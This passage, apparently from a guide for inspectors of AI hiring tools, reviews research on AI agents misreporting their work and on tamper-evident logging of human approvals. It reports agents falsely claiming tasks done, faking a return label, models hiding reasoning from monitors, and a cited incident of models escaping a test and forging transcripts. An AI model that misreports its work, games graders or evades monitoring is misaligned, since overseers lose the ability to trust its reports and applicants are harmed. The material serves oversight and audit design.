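Sethi and colleagues did not test approvals, but approval notes could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent requests the recruiter's decision from the applicant-tracking system, and the system returns "ok" with an empty decision field. The agent might then write "approved". A simple fix would be for the tracking system to return an explicit error when the recruiter has not decided.

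A change to the prompt also reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. The researchers instructed the model to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before every answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had returned nothing usable. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers audited included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails, so an inspector could reasonably ask a provider whether its own prompt does. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because a model from the same family as the main one graded the responses, and the researchers checked its grades against one person's judgement of 30 responses.

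### Misreports in real coding sessions

Laboratory tasks do not show how often this happens in daily use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model, and checked samples of its output, to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by stating that something was finished, tested or deployed when it was not.

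That figure is a share of episodes, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so even if each occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain one. But the study could find only the misreports that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of misalignment fell, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often.

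In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent reported that it had met a condition set by the developer, despite visible evidence that it had not. These episodes are the closest match in the field data to a false approval note. Tang and colleagues also describe agents that ignored an instruction to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval. They report cases of serious damage in which an agent acted without authorisation, for instance by finalising a software release without confirmation.

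The agent revealed few of these errors itself. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%, and the developer had to object in 91.49%. Developers can readily object because they can click the new button and see that nothing happens. A recruiter who reads that the agent has considered all 300 applications gets no such feedback.

Users have a similar impression. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected failures that people had described on Reddit, including agents misrepresenting their actions, and asked 73 experienced users to rate them. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are perceptions, and coding communities were among the largest in the sample, but the results give little reason to expect that reviewers will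 catch a serious misreport unaided.

### How training can reward apparent success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim of completion scores as high as completed work, and an honest admission of partial work may score lower. This hardly matters on easy tasks, where an agent that claims to have done the work has usually done it. It matters more on long, tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

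Smyth and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their results. Another is that the training tasks were all easy enough to finish, so training never distinguished finishing a task from reporting it finished, and the difference appeared only on harder tasks. They did not test either explanation. The first has some support, because OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

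A case from another benchmark shows how a score can favour an agent that deceives the user. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for task completion, so training on that score would teach agents to fake the label.

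Training can also make reports more honest. OpenAI reports that training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure reduced the kind of false claims o3 had made. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the training, so this does not prove that the training failed, but it suggests that an inspector should not accept "the developer has trained the model to be honest" as an answer. It would be better to ask the provider whether the graders compared the agent's reports with a record of its actions. A provider that built its hiring tool on another company's model may be unable to answer.

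### Visible reasoning

A model's visible reasoning is likely to be better evidence than its final message, because the model may need that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in the Transformer, the architecture used by nearly all leading AI systems, a sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text, which the model uses as working memory. On a hard enough problem, part of the model's reasoning should therefore appear in the text.

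Reading a model's reasoning is useful in practice. If a hiring agent's reasoning contained the sentence "the two-year gap suggests she has small children", an investigator would have a very good lead. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI judged most of the leading reasoning models it tested to be fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and found that longer reasoning made them more so.

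The argument about working memory is weaker for hiring than it looks, because scoring one application is a short task. A model may be able to do it without writing down what decided the score, and the paragraph it writes about qualifications may have had little to do with the result. Reasoning text that shows no problem is therefore much weaker evidence than text that reveals one.

An AI system's stated reasoning may also be losing value as evidence. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* called the monitoring of reasoning promising but fragile, because developers could easily lose it through their choices. It recommended that, all else equal, they avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, had evidence that many of the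 properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives two of the reasons. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to. The institute has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use, and an employer has no obvious reason to fear that its ranking tool is hiding something on purpose. The first change matters more for hiring, because a model that needs less written working leaves less for an inspector to read.

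### How far the results carry over to a ranking tool

Most of this evidence concerns coding agents. Tang and colleagues studied only coding agents, and OverclaimBench tested its models in programs made for coding, although two of its five tasks involved documents rather than code. How well the findings apply to the hiring tool depends on how the provider built it.

A simple ranking model that returns a number for each application writes no final message, so it cannot overclaim, although its scores may still be wrong or unfair. If the harness feeds applications to an agent one at a time, the agent cannot skip any, though it may still misread one. The OverclaimBench results are most relevant to an agent that receives a folder of 300 applications, decides which to open and then writes a summary. Such an agent would probably overclaim sometimes, but neither the 67.9% nor the 80.4% figure can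 be used to estimate how often.

In one respect, the tool-failure study applies more directly to hiring agents, which also look up values in internal databases. Its main weakness is that it tested an old model.

*AgentDecept* is the study closest to the case of an agent that sends letters. Its 477 task variants take place in simulated email, shopping, payment and similar applications, and each puts some pressure on the agent, such as a limit on how often it may use a service. Of the nine models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deceptive reports. In one task it used up its quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An agent that sends rejection letters could make a similar false report.

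Claude Opus 5, by contrast, produced no deceptive reports in the *AgentDecept* runs on which the judging model reached a verdict, yet it misled in 59.0% of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The two benchmarks use different definitions, and Zhang and colleagues count an omission only if the agent had already observed the missing fact. Even so, a good result on one kind of task does not show that a model will report honestly on another. A provider that wants to rely on its agent's reports should test their accuracy on hiring tasks, using the same prompts and databases as the employer.

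### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports are still useful to an inspector because they are easy to produce and often accurate. Even in a study where every tool call failed, between 75% and 90% of responses were honest, depending on the prompt. A self-report can also contain information that is hard to find elsewhere, such as which of 300 applications the agent had trouble reading.

An AI system's own report is best used as a set of claims to check. "All applications reviewed" gives an inspector little to check, but "application 212: degree certificate missing, scored on work history only" can be compared with the file in a minute. An employer could require its AI system to write one such line per applicant, then check a random sample against the files. If 10% of the lines were false, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false line. If only 2% were false,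 the chance would be 45%, so finding no false lines in a sample of that size would not rule out that error rate.

An admission of fault deserves more weight than a claim of success. If training and prompts push agents towards claiming success, that pressure is less likely to explain an admission. This is more an argument than a measured result, because OverclaimBench did not count agents that touched every file and wrongly reported a gap, and Xu and colleagues also leave such cases out. The stated reason for a failure needs separate checking, because some models in the tool-failure study declined to answer and cited a restriction that did not exist. If the agent writes that it could not open application 212 because of a privacy policy, the inspector should take seriously the report that it could not open the application, and look up the policy.

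An agent's admissions can also be evidence about the reviewer. Suppose the agent wrote that it had failed to read 14 applications, and the recruiter confirmed all 300 rejections without opening those 14. That would be some of the best evidence an inspector could find that oversight had failed. Employers may realize this too, and a provider could please them by instructing the agent to leave out its doubts. An inspector should therefore ask for the agent's instructions along with its reports.

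The approval note is the one self-report that should carry no weight as proof. The system in which the recruiter logs in and decides can record the approval directly. If the agent can write to the same field, the inspector cannot tell the recruiter's decision from the agent's account of it, so the record should come from a component that the agent cannot write to. Often that will be the harness's log, which is better evidence than the model's prose, but it can have gaps, and whoever runs the harness may be able to edit it afterwards.

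## How a log can be made to reveal later changes

Logs that software firms advertise as "immutable" are usually tamper-evident, which means they reveal changes but do not prevent them. They are almost never literally immutable, because whoever controls a disk can overwrite it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest log keeper from altering digital records, so they aim to expose the alteration. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) likewise promise only that an intruder cannot modify or destroy earlier entries undetectably. In an earlier paper on the method, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, they add that preventing deletion requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

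### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one character produces a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who keeps only the hash of a file can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

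A hash chain applies this to a growing log by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose the hiring tool writes three entries about applicant 212. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

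| Entry | Hash stored at the time | Hash after someone changes entry 2 to "reviewed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool proposes rejection | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. Not reviewed | b27c | 5e14 |
| 3. Rejection letter sent | 81d0 | c6a3 |

The applicant complains, and a manager changes entry 2 from "not reviewed" to "reviewed". An inspector who recomputes the chain gets 5e14 for entry 2, but the log still contains b27c, so the mismatch reveals the change. If the manager also replaces b27c with 5e14, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash should now be c6a3 but is still 81d0. To hide the change, the manager has to replace every hash from entry 2 onwards.

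Nothing prevents this, because the formula is public and an ordinary laptop can recompute a million hashes in about a second. Once the manager has replaced both hashes, the log is consistent, and the inspector can't distinguish it from the log of a recruiter who did review the application. The original final hash, 81d0, would expose the change only if someone outside the manager's control had kept it. An email to the works council that evening, reading "3 entries, 81d0", would be enough. A record like this of the log's length and latest hash is called a checkpoint.

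Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested both situations on a simulated agent log of 10,000 entries. When they edited single entries at ten positions, a hash chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the last entry, which has no later hash to check it against. They then created ten forks, which are alternative, internally consistent versions of the log. The chain revealed none of them, but comparing the log with checkpoints stored elsewhere revealed all ten.

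*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) accepts the same weakness in its program, PunkGo, which records what AI agents do on a user's own computer and can hold risky actions until a person approves them. The log withstands an agent's attempts to rewrite it, but anyone with administrator rights can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. That may be acceptable on a personal computer, where the log serves the administrator, but in an inspection the administrator works for the employer under investigation.

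### Signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone can use the public key to check that the private key's holder signed exactly this data. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, proposes a signed receipt for every action an agent takes, which a stranger could verify without the operator's software. These receipts would reveal changes by anyone who lacks the private key, but not by an employer that holds it, since the employer could sign a new set of receipts.

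Signatures are more useful when someone other than the log keeper makes them. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the record of a human approval include a signature or token tying the approver to the specific action. If the recruiter's private key were on a personal smart card, the employer could not change "not reviewed" to "reviewed" and sign the new entry without the recruiter's help, as it could if the key were on its own server.

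The log keeper's own signature has a different use, which is to prevent the employer from plausibly denying that it issued a checkpoint. If the employer signs contradictory checkpoints for the works council and the inspector, the two together prove misconduct.

Schneier and Kelsey found a way to protect old entries even when an intruder takes over the machine that writes the log. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with its hash and erases the old one. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives at 15:00 cannot work out the key used at 14:00 or forge the 14:00 entry. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact.

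This works well against intruders but less well against an employer, because the employer controls the machine from the first entry and could keep a copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log keeper may be dishonest from the start, which is the safer assumption for an inspection, but their method needs outsiders to check the log often.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a long chain, the log keeper must supply the chain from that entry up to the latest checkpoint. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the size of such a proof at up to 800 megabytes. They reduced it to 3 kilobytes by using a tree of hashes.

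The tree is known as a Merkle tree. For a log with four entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It then hashes those two results together to get a single hash, the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the employer gives the inspector the entry, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The inspector hashes entry 3, hashes the result together with the hash of entry 4, and then hashes the joint hash of entries 1 and 2 together with that result. If the final hash equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form.

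The proof for four entries took two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang's measurements fit this pattern, with proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for 10,000 entries. The inspector can also check one applicant's entry without receiving anyone else's.

A second kind of proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example with seven entries. Someone who holds the root of the first four needs only one more hash, covering entries 5 to 7. Combining it with the old root should give the new root. If the employer had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the result would not match the new root. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

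### Outside witnesses

Laurie and colleagues specified certificate transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Anyone can download these logs and recompute their roots, and several organisations do so continuously.

The checks can detect a change of a single bit. In June 2021, one bit flipped in the hash of entry 65,562,066 of Yeti2022, a log run by DigiCert. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, reports that Google's monitoring and other observers noticed the error. DigiCert could not repair the log, because that would have required finding an input that matched the wrong hash. As far as anyone knows, the error was an accident. The checks don't show what caused a change, so a mismatch in an employer's log would be a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud.

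Even with published checkpoints, a log keeper can show different versions of the log to different people. The employer could keep one log with "not reviewed" for the works council and another with "reviewed" for the inspector, each consistent with what its reader had seen before. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave the remedy outside their specification.

The usual remedy is a witness, an outside party that vouches for checkpoints. A witness signs a checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with those it signed before, according to transparency.dev, a website about verifiable logs. If the inspector accepts only checkpoints signed by the witness, and the witness is honest, the employer cannot get two conflicting versions of the log accepted. Public witness services are still new. The website lists test witnesses and describes its production witness as still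 in preparation.

Instead of using a public network, a single employer could send the checkpoints, which contain no information about applicants, to the works council, an outside auditor or the market surveillance authority. This witness only needs to file the emails, as long as the inspector later compares them with the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. A works council may meet that assumption because, although it has its own interests, it seldom has reason to help management falsify records.

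The interval between checkpoints determines how long the employer can rewrite an entry without detection. If the employer sends a checkpoint every midnight, a manager has ten hours to change an entry from 14:00. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that an agent producing one event per second, with a checkpoint every 100 events, leaves a gap of 100 seconds. Shorter intervals are better, but even a daily checkpoint would prevent the most likely fraud in hiring, which is rewriting an entry after a rejected applicant complains, since applicants rarely complain before midnight on the same day.

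### What each method withstands

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it withstands. Its definitions suggest grade 1 for write-once storage and grade 2 for blockchain anchoring (storing checkpoints in a public database that no single party can rewrite), though the paper grades neither.

| Kind of record | Grade | What it protects against | What it does not protect against |
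|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 0 | Nothing | A false statement by the agent |
| An ordinary log under the provider's or employer's control | 1 | The agent rewriting its own record | The provider or employer editing the file |
| Write-once storage on the employer's premises | 1 | Edits to entries already on the disk | The employer replacing the whole disk |
| Signed entries in a Merkle tree, with an outside witness holding the roots | 2 | Undetected edits by the provider or employer after the root reaches the witness | False entries written before then |
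| The same, with the roots on a blockchain | 2 | Undetected edits after the root reaches the blockchain | False entries written before then |
| Entries made inside attested hardware, with an outside witness holding the roots | 3 | The provider fabricating entries before the root reaches the witness | A compromise of the hardware or its keys |

Write-once storage gets a low grade because the employer can write a new disk with a different history and throw away the old one. If an outside archive held the disk, the record would arguably deserve a 2. Some firms sell write-once appliances, but Crosby and Wallach note that their security depends on the appliances working correctly.

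A write-once disk has one advantage over a witness, because it preserves the entries themselves. A witness who holds only the root can prove that the log has changed but cannot restore the original. If the changed entry is as simple as the one about applicant 212, the inspector could try putting back "not reviewed", recompute the chain, and check whether the result is 81d0. But if the manager had replaced a paragraph of the recruiter's notes, the inspector could not realistically guess the original wording. It therefore makes sense to use both a witness and an off-site copy of the log.

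Attested hardware is a processor with a sealed area, or enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The processor issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running in the enclave. The inspector compares this statement with a published description of the approved code and checks that the key used to sign the log entries belongs to that enclave. The inspector then checks the entries against the witnessed root. Only the approved code can sign an entry, so the provider cannot simply invent one.

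No grade covers a compromise of the enclave itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that attestation proves which code ran, but not that it behaved correctly. An enclave also cannot identify the person at the recruiter's desk.

"Automatically generated evidence of human oversight" suggests grade 2 as the minimum for high-risk systems and grade 3 for safety-critical ones, but describes these levels as placeholders. In the paper's numerical model of an audit, none of the four original faults required grade 3. When the model also included a provider that fabricates records before lodging them, every audit with evidence below grade 3 failed in the worst case. Although the model uses assumed values, grade 2 seems to be enough for hiring if the main worry is an employer that rewrites its log after a complaint, but not if the inspector suspects that the records were false from the beginning.

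An audit gets the evidence grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If an employer has a witnessed log of every click but records which recruiter uses each account in a spreadsheet that any manager can edit, a finding about who reviewed an application gets a grade of 1 at best.

### A proposal to anchor approvals on a blockchain

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes using a blockchain to protect evidence of human approvals, along with messages between agents and the tools they use. The proposal responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which documented attempts to forge, edit or delete transcript evidence. A log that agents can edit in this way should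 not receive even grade 1.

For an approval in the hiring case, Brömme's method would work like this:

1. Software captures the approval request and the recruiter's decision.
2. It converts them into a fixed format. Two programs that write the same approval with the fields in a different order would otherwise get different hashes.
3. It hashes the result.
4. It stores the hash on the blockchain, outside the environment in which the agent runs.
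5. It issues a certificate linking the hash to details such as the time and the type of event.
6. Later, an auditor hashes the employer's copy of the approval and compares the two hashes.

The approval itself stays in the employer's storage, and the hash on the blockchain is of little use without it. Brömme suggests that human approvals and other high-impact events may need to be anchored immediately or individually, while routine messages can go in batches under a single Merkle root.

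Brömme acknowledges that a matching hash shows only that the approval record existed in this form by the time the blockchain recorded it. It does not prove who wrote the record, whether that person had the authority to approve anything, or whether the content is true. Brömme adds that compromised logging software could suppress the real exchange and anchor a harmless substitute. Even a faithful record does not establish legal compliance, because a firm can accurately document a badly designed control. The paper describes an architecture and contains no test of its performance or security.

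A blockchain timestamp also may not show whether a person approved a decision before it took effect. Suppose the blockchain recorded the hash of the recruiter's approval at 14:45, and the rejection letter went out at 14:41. The record shows that nobody wrote the approval after a complaint the following week, but the recruiter could still have written it after the letter was sent. Brömme would add sequence numbers and links between events, but if the employer's own software assigns them, the inspector has to trust that software. It would be better to release the letter only after the blockchain has confirmed the approval. The time the letter reached the applicant's mail server would then help show that the approval came first.

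### Whether a blockchain adds anything to a witnessed log

Brömme accepts that a timestamping service or a transparency log could replace the blockchain, under different assumptions about whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a system that uses a blockchain, make the best case for using one. A public blockchain removes the need, present with the other methods, for the parties to a dispute to have agreed in advance on a log, a timestamping service or a signing key that they all trust. The checkpoint also survives if the log's operator goes out of business.

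This is an advantage when two companies' agents have dealt with each other and the companies have no auditor in common. It matters much less when an authority inspects an employer, because the law could name a witness or the authority could act as one. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves conclude that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. For internal audits, they consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient.

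Even a blockchain requires some prior agreement, because the inspector has to know which account belongs to the hiring tool. Otherwise, an employer could store two histories from two accounts and later reveal only the more flattering one. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each recorder publishes its account separately, for instance in a signed statement. That would prevent selective disclosure only if the employer had to register the account before using it, and registering a witness would be just as easy.

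Cost alone does not settle whether to use a blockchain or a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, at assumed prices, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They did not compare their system with a witnessed log, so their results do not show that a blockchain detects anything a witness would miss. For a hiring tool, a witness seems to do the same job with a simpler system. A blockchain might be worth adding as a second witness if people fear that the first will disappear or collude with the employer.

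### False entries are protected too

Schneier and Kelsey observe that no security measure can protect the entries a machine writes after an attacker has gained control of it, because it will write whatever the attacker wants. An employer that runs its own log has that control from the start. It could set the software to write "reviewed" for every applicant, and a witness would still sign the root of the false log.

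Early checkpoints still make lying harder, because the employer has to lie before it knows who will complain. A manager who can rewrite the log after a complaint needs to change only one entry, but an employer that cannot do this would have to falsify all 300 in advance. If it did not also falsify the times, the log would show 300 reviews eight seconds apart, which an inspector would find hard to believe. The employer could instead leave an event out of the log. Chains, signatures and checkpoints cannot reveal such an omission, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues.

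Even an honest employer's log can contain false entries. A programmer may have decided, without much thought, that the tool should write "reviewed" whenever the recruiter clicks "confirm". The inspector would then receive 300 unaltered entries, each with a valid proof, and still not know whether the recruiter had opened any of the applications.

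## How an independent record exposes what a log leaves out

A log that nobody has altered can still be missing events. A log has integrity if its entries are unchanged since the software wrote them, and coverage if it contains every relevant event. Suppose the hiring agent sends 300 rejection letters in a day, and its log lists 297, each with a recruiter's approval. The hash chain is intact and matches the checkpoint held by the works council. Only the mail server's list of 300 deliveries shows that three letters are missing from the log.

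*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests software that decides whether an AI agent may take each action and stores every decision in a hash chain. Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the software had already sent out. Every chain still passed verification, because losing the newest entries leaves the links between the remaining ones intact. Shaw could detect the losses only because the program requesting the decisions had kept its own list of the answers.

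A log can also contain an entry that is too incomplete to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. A similar entry in hiring would be "Rejection letter sent" with no applicant number. The paper therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the record and whether the record keeps enough fields to reconstruct it.

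### What makes a claim about an agent checkable

An inspector cannot test "a recruiter reviews every rejection" as it stands. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, someone must first specify four things:

- the policy that the actions should meet, including its version;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
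- the rule for getting from the records to a verdict.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that any action broke the policy. It is supported if every action in the records complied and there is evidence that the records captured every action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor says which record is missing.

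The method comes from financial auditing, where auditors check separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the books contain every event. To check for missing events, they start from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace them into the books. An AI agent's log usually has no outside source to compare it with.

The paper proves that a rule that reads only the log cannot detect an action the log omits. Consider two possible histories of the same day. In the first, the hiring agent sends 299 letters, all approved. In the second, it sends the same 299 letters and one more that nobody approved, and its log omits the extra letter. The two logs are identical, so the rule must return the same verdict in both cases on the claim that every letter was approved. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first,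 so a rule that never returns a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable".

Signatures and outside checkpoints of the same log don't help, because they would also be identical on both days. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signed records of agents' work for the software company JFrog, but acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that every relevant fact was included.

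Disproving a claim takes much less. One letter without an approval is enough, provided that the record of approvals is complete for the period.

The proof concerns rules that are never wrong, which is a higher standard than auditors normally require. The paper does not address sampling or how large an error has to be to matter. An inspector may have good reasons to believe that an employer's log is complete, such as thorough testing of the software, but those reasons must come from outside the log.

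### One claim about emails, with five states of the evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the method to a firm whose agent summarises a folder of legal documents and sends documents from it by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The records were invented for teaching and no agent was run, so the case illustrates the method without measuring how well it works.

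The paper first rewrites the statement as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. Three logs are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, the server that every external email must pass through.

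The new claim is much narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. A firm could prove the narrow claim and keep advertising the broad one, so an inspector should compare the two before opening any log.

In State A, the auditor has only the settings. These show that the agent may email any address and that an approval step is configured, but not what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

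In State B, three records match for one email. The agent's log names a grant, the server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway's record shows that the email was delivered at 10:02:15. This email met the policy, but verifying the claim about March still requires matching records for every other delivery.

Another email, sent to a press address, is in **State C**, which means it has a confirmation but no grant. The agent's log shows that someone using Alvarez's account gave a confirmation in the agent's chat window. But the confirmation doesn't identify a grant, and the server's complete log contains no grant that matches the email. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

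A third email illustrates **State D**, a lost log. The agent's log records no grant for this email and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the paper treats the email as undecidable. It treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In one scenario, an agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three emails with attachments, but the email gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot tell which unless the gateway also records which program sent each message.

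State D is a problem for regulators because, if a missing log always leads to "undecidable", a firm with something to hide is better off losing the log. The AI Act's duty to keep logs only partly prevents this, since it covers logs generated by the high-risk system and may not cover those of a separate authorisation server. The paper doesn't settle who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. It would be reasonable for the firm to bear it whenever the firm controlled the lost record.

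### Approvals tied to one action

In State C, Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but the confirmation is weak evidence of this because the agent's own software wrote it. That software also supplied the recipient listed next to the confirmation in the log, so nobody else can tell what Alvarez saw before clicking. The grant, however, is stored on a server that the agent cannot write to. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment, the grant no longer covers the email.

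European payment law already requires the code that authorises a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. A recruiter's approval that worked the same way would be linked to applicant 212, the decision to reject, and the hash of the letter, so it would not cover a letter that the agent rewrote afterwards.

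If the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the recruiter approves the agent's description of the letter, which may differ from the letter itself. The screen should therefore take its contents directly from the action waiting to run. An employer probably cannot just turn on a setting for this, since Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs that run agents and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

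An approval can also go out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes tying each approval to a single execution and to the circumstances in which the person gave it. If someone approves the payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment. Similarly, if a recruiter approves a rejection because a degree certificate is missing and the certificate then arrives, the approval should lapse and the case should go back to the recruiter.

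None of this ensures that the recruiter thinks about the decisions. If a hiring policy allows large batches, a recruiter could approve 300 rejections with one click, and the log of grants would still be flawless. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reasonably defends batch approvals on the ground that approving every action separately may invite automation bias.

### The Hearsay study

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested on real agents whether a second record makes a difference. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did.

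The study began with an audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding. In all sixteen, only the framework's own harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept no record designed for auditing that an outsider could rely on. The other three kept a log whose entries are added but never changed or deleted, though the framework itself writes it. Language models did most of the reading, and models from two vendors gave the same result, that no framework kept a record an outsider could check. A commercial hiring tool might keep a better record, but an inspector should not assume that it does.

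In the main experiment, five of these harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks with models from three vendors, for a total of 364 runs. The researchers had rebuilt eight of the tasks from real production failures and taken the other six from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. They also made altered copies of the run records, each with one item removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of people then read records and had to identify the fault the agent was dealing with and say whether the record had been altered.

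| Reader | Identified the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The readers understood the records well but could not check them. Gemini found the most alterations, largely because it flagged records indiscriminately. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Newer models may read more carefully, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

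The models also overstated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An inspector who asks a language model to summarise an agent's log should expect the summary to sound better supported than it is.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second log, which they call the ledger, outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that the agent started and every file that it changed. A short program compared the two records. Anything that appeared only in the ledger was an omission from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record was an invention or a rewrite.

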